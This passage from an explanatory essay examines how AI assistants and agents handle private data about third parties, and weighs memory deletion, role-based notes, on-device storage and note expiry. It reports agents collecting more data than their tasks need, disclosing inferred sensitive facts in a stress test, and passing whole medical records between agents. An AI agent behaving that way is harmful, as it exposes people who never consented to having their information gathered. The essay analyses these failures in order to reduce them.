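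An instruction to avoid unnecessary data reduced excess collection to 11.8 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2 to 36.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the excess collection remained in all five models given the instruction. The researchers recommend limiting what the tools can return. A calendar tool that answers only "free" or "busy" would let an agent plan R.'s shifts without reading the title of the Thursday appointment. But someone has to build that tool, and most people connect a whole calendar.

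After each task, the researchers turned off the tools and asked the agent about a sensitive fact. Disclosure was highest, averaging 53.3 percent, in tasks where unneeded records allowed the agent to infer something, such as a pregnancy from a list of purchases. This was a deliberate stress test, so it does not show how often agents would reveal such facts in ordinary use. It does show why collection matters for aggregation, since an agent that fetches five records to answer one question has already gathered most of the information it would need to infer a sensitive fact.

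When several agents divide a task, they can pass each other more private data than the task needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient an appointment confirmation with no unneeded private data but passed the patient's complete medical record to another agent. Across 1,000 scenarios with five older models, including GPT-4o, unneeded private data appeared in 27.2 percent of final outputs and 68.8 percent of messages between agents. The benchmark counts any unnecessary transfer as a leak, even if no person reads it. But systems often log these messages, and a provider that promises to delete a chat would have to find and delete the logged copies too.

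### To erase R., the system has to find R.

CAMP keeps one register for a whole conversation, and SP-Mem keeps one memory per user. Neither keeps a running total for each person mentioned, which R. would need. To build one, the software would have to work out which remarks concern the same person and store them together, creating the kind of profile of R. that the total was meant to prevent.

Thorough deletion also requires the assistant to assemble the mosaic. If the colleague asks it to forget R., a search for the name will miss the remark about "someone on my team". To find such remarks, the assistant has to collect every remark that might concern R. in one list.

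A provider could make the list briefly, delete the remarks and then delete the list. A profile that exists for a few seconds is much less dangerous than one that lasts for months, so this is a reasonable way to handle a single request, but it does not work for continuous tracking, which needs a record of what came before. Keeping only a score for each person, without the remarks behind it, would not help much. Anyone who saw an unusually high score next to R.'s initial would learn that the account contained something sensitive about R. Scrambling the initial would not hide much, because someone who knew the office could scramble each colleague's initial in the same way and look for a match.

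Storing roles instead of names would make linking harder. If the notes say only "a colleague" and the user has twelve colleagues, a reader cannot tell whether the four remarks concern one person or several. If each remark is equally likely to be about any of the twelve, the ratio of 5 for the remark about Thursdays falls to about (5 + 11) ÷ 12, or 1.3, for any one colleague. Together, the four remarks then raise the chance that R. is in treatment from 2 percent to only about 4 percent.

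That protection also removes information the assistant needs for a rota, since it no longer knows whose late shifts to avoid. Kaneko and colleagues found a comparable loss of coherence when they anonymised an assistant's summaries. Replacing a name with a role also protects someone only if other people share that role. A user may have twelve colleagues but has one manager and perhaps one brother, so a note about "the user's manager" identifies that person as well as a name would.

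Keeping memory on the user's device would prevent searches for R. across accounts, and a court could not order the provider to preserve notes it never had. The device could also do the linking, so the provider would never receive the resulting profile. But if the model runs on the provider's servers, the device has to send the relevant notes with each question, and they may end up in the provider's logs. Full protection from the provider would require running the model on the device too. Even then, the colleague could read the notes, and a court could order the colleague to hand over the phone.

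Short expiry needs no links, because each note is deleted at a set age whether or not the system knows whom it concerns. The system has to count each note's age from the original remark, or an assistant that rewrites its notes every month would keep renewing them. A provider could keep notes about the user for longer and delete notes about anyone else after, say, 30 days. The software would then only have to determine whether a note is about somebody other than the user, which is much easier than identifying that person. It would sometimes get this wrong, especially when a note describes two people.

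Expiry would make the assistant less useful to anyone who needs it to remember another person, such as a carer whose father has dementia. The carer could exempt the father by name, and the assistant would keep notes on his medicines and moods for as long as they matter. It would then hold a profile of him, but the carer would have openly asked for it, and notes about everyone else would still expire.
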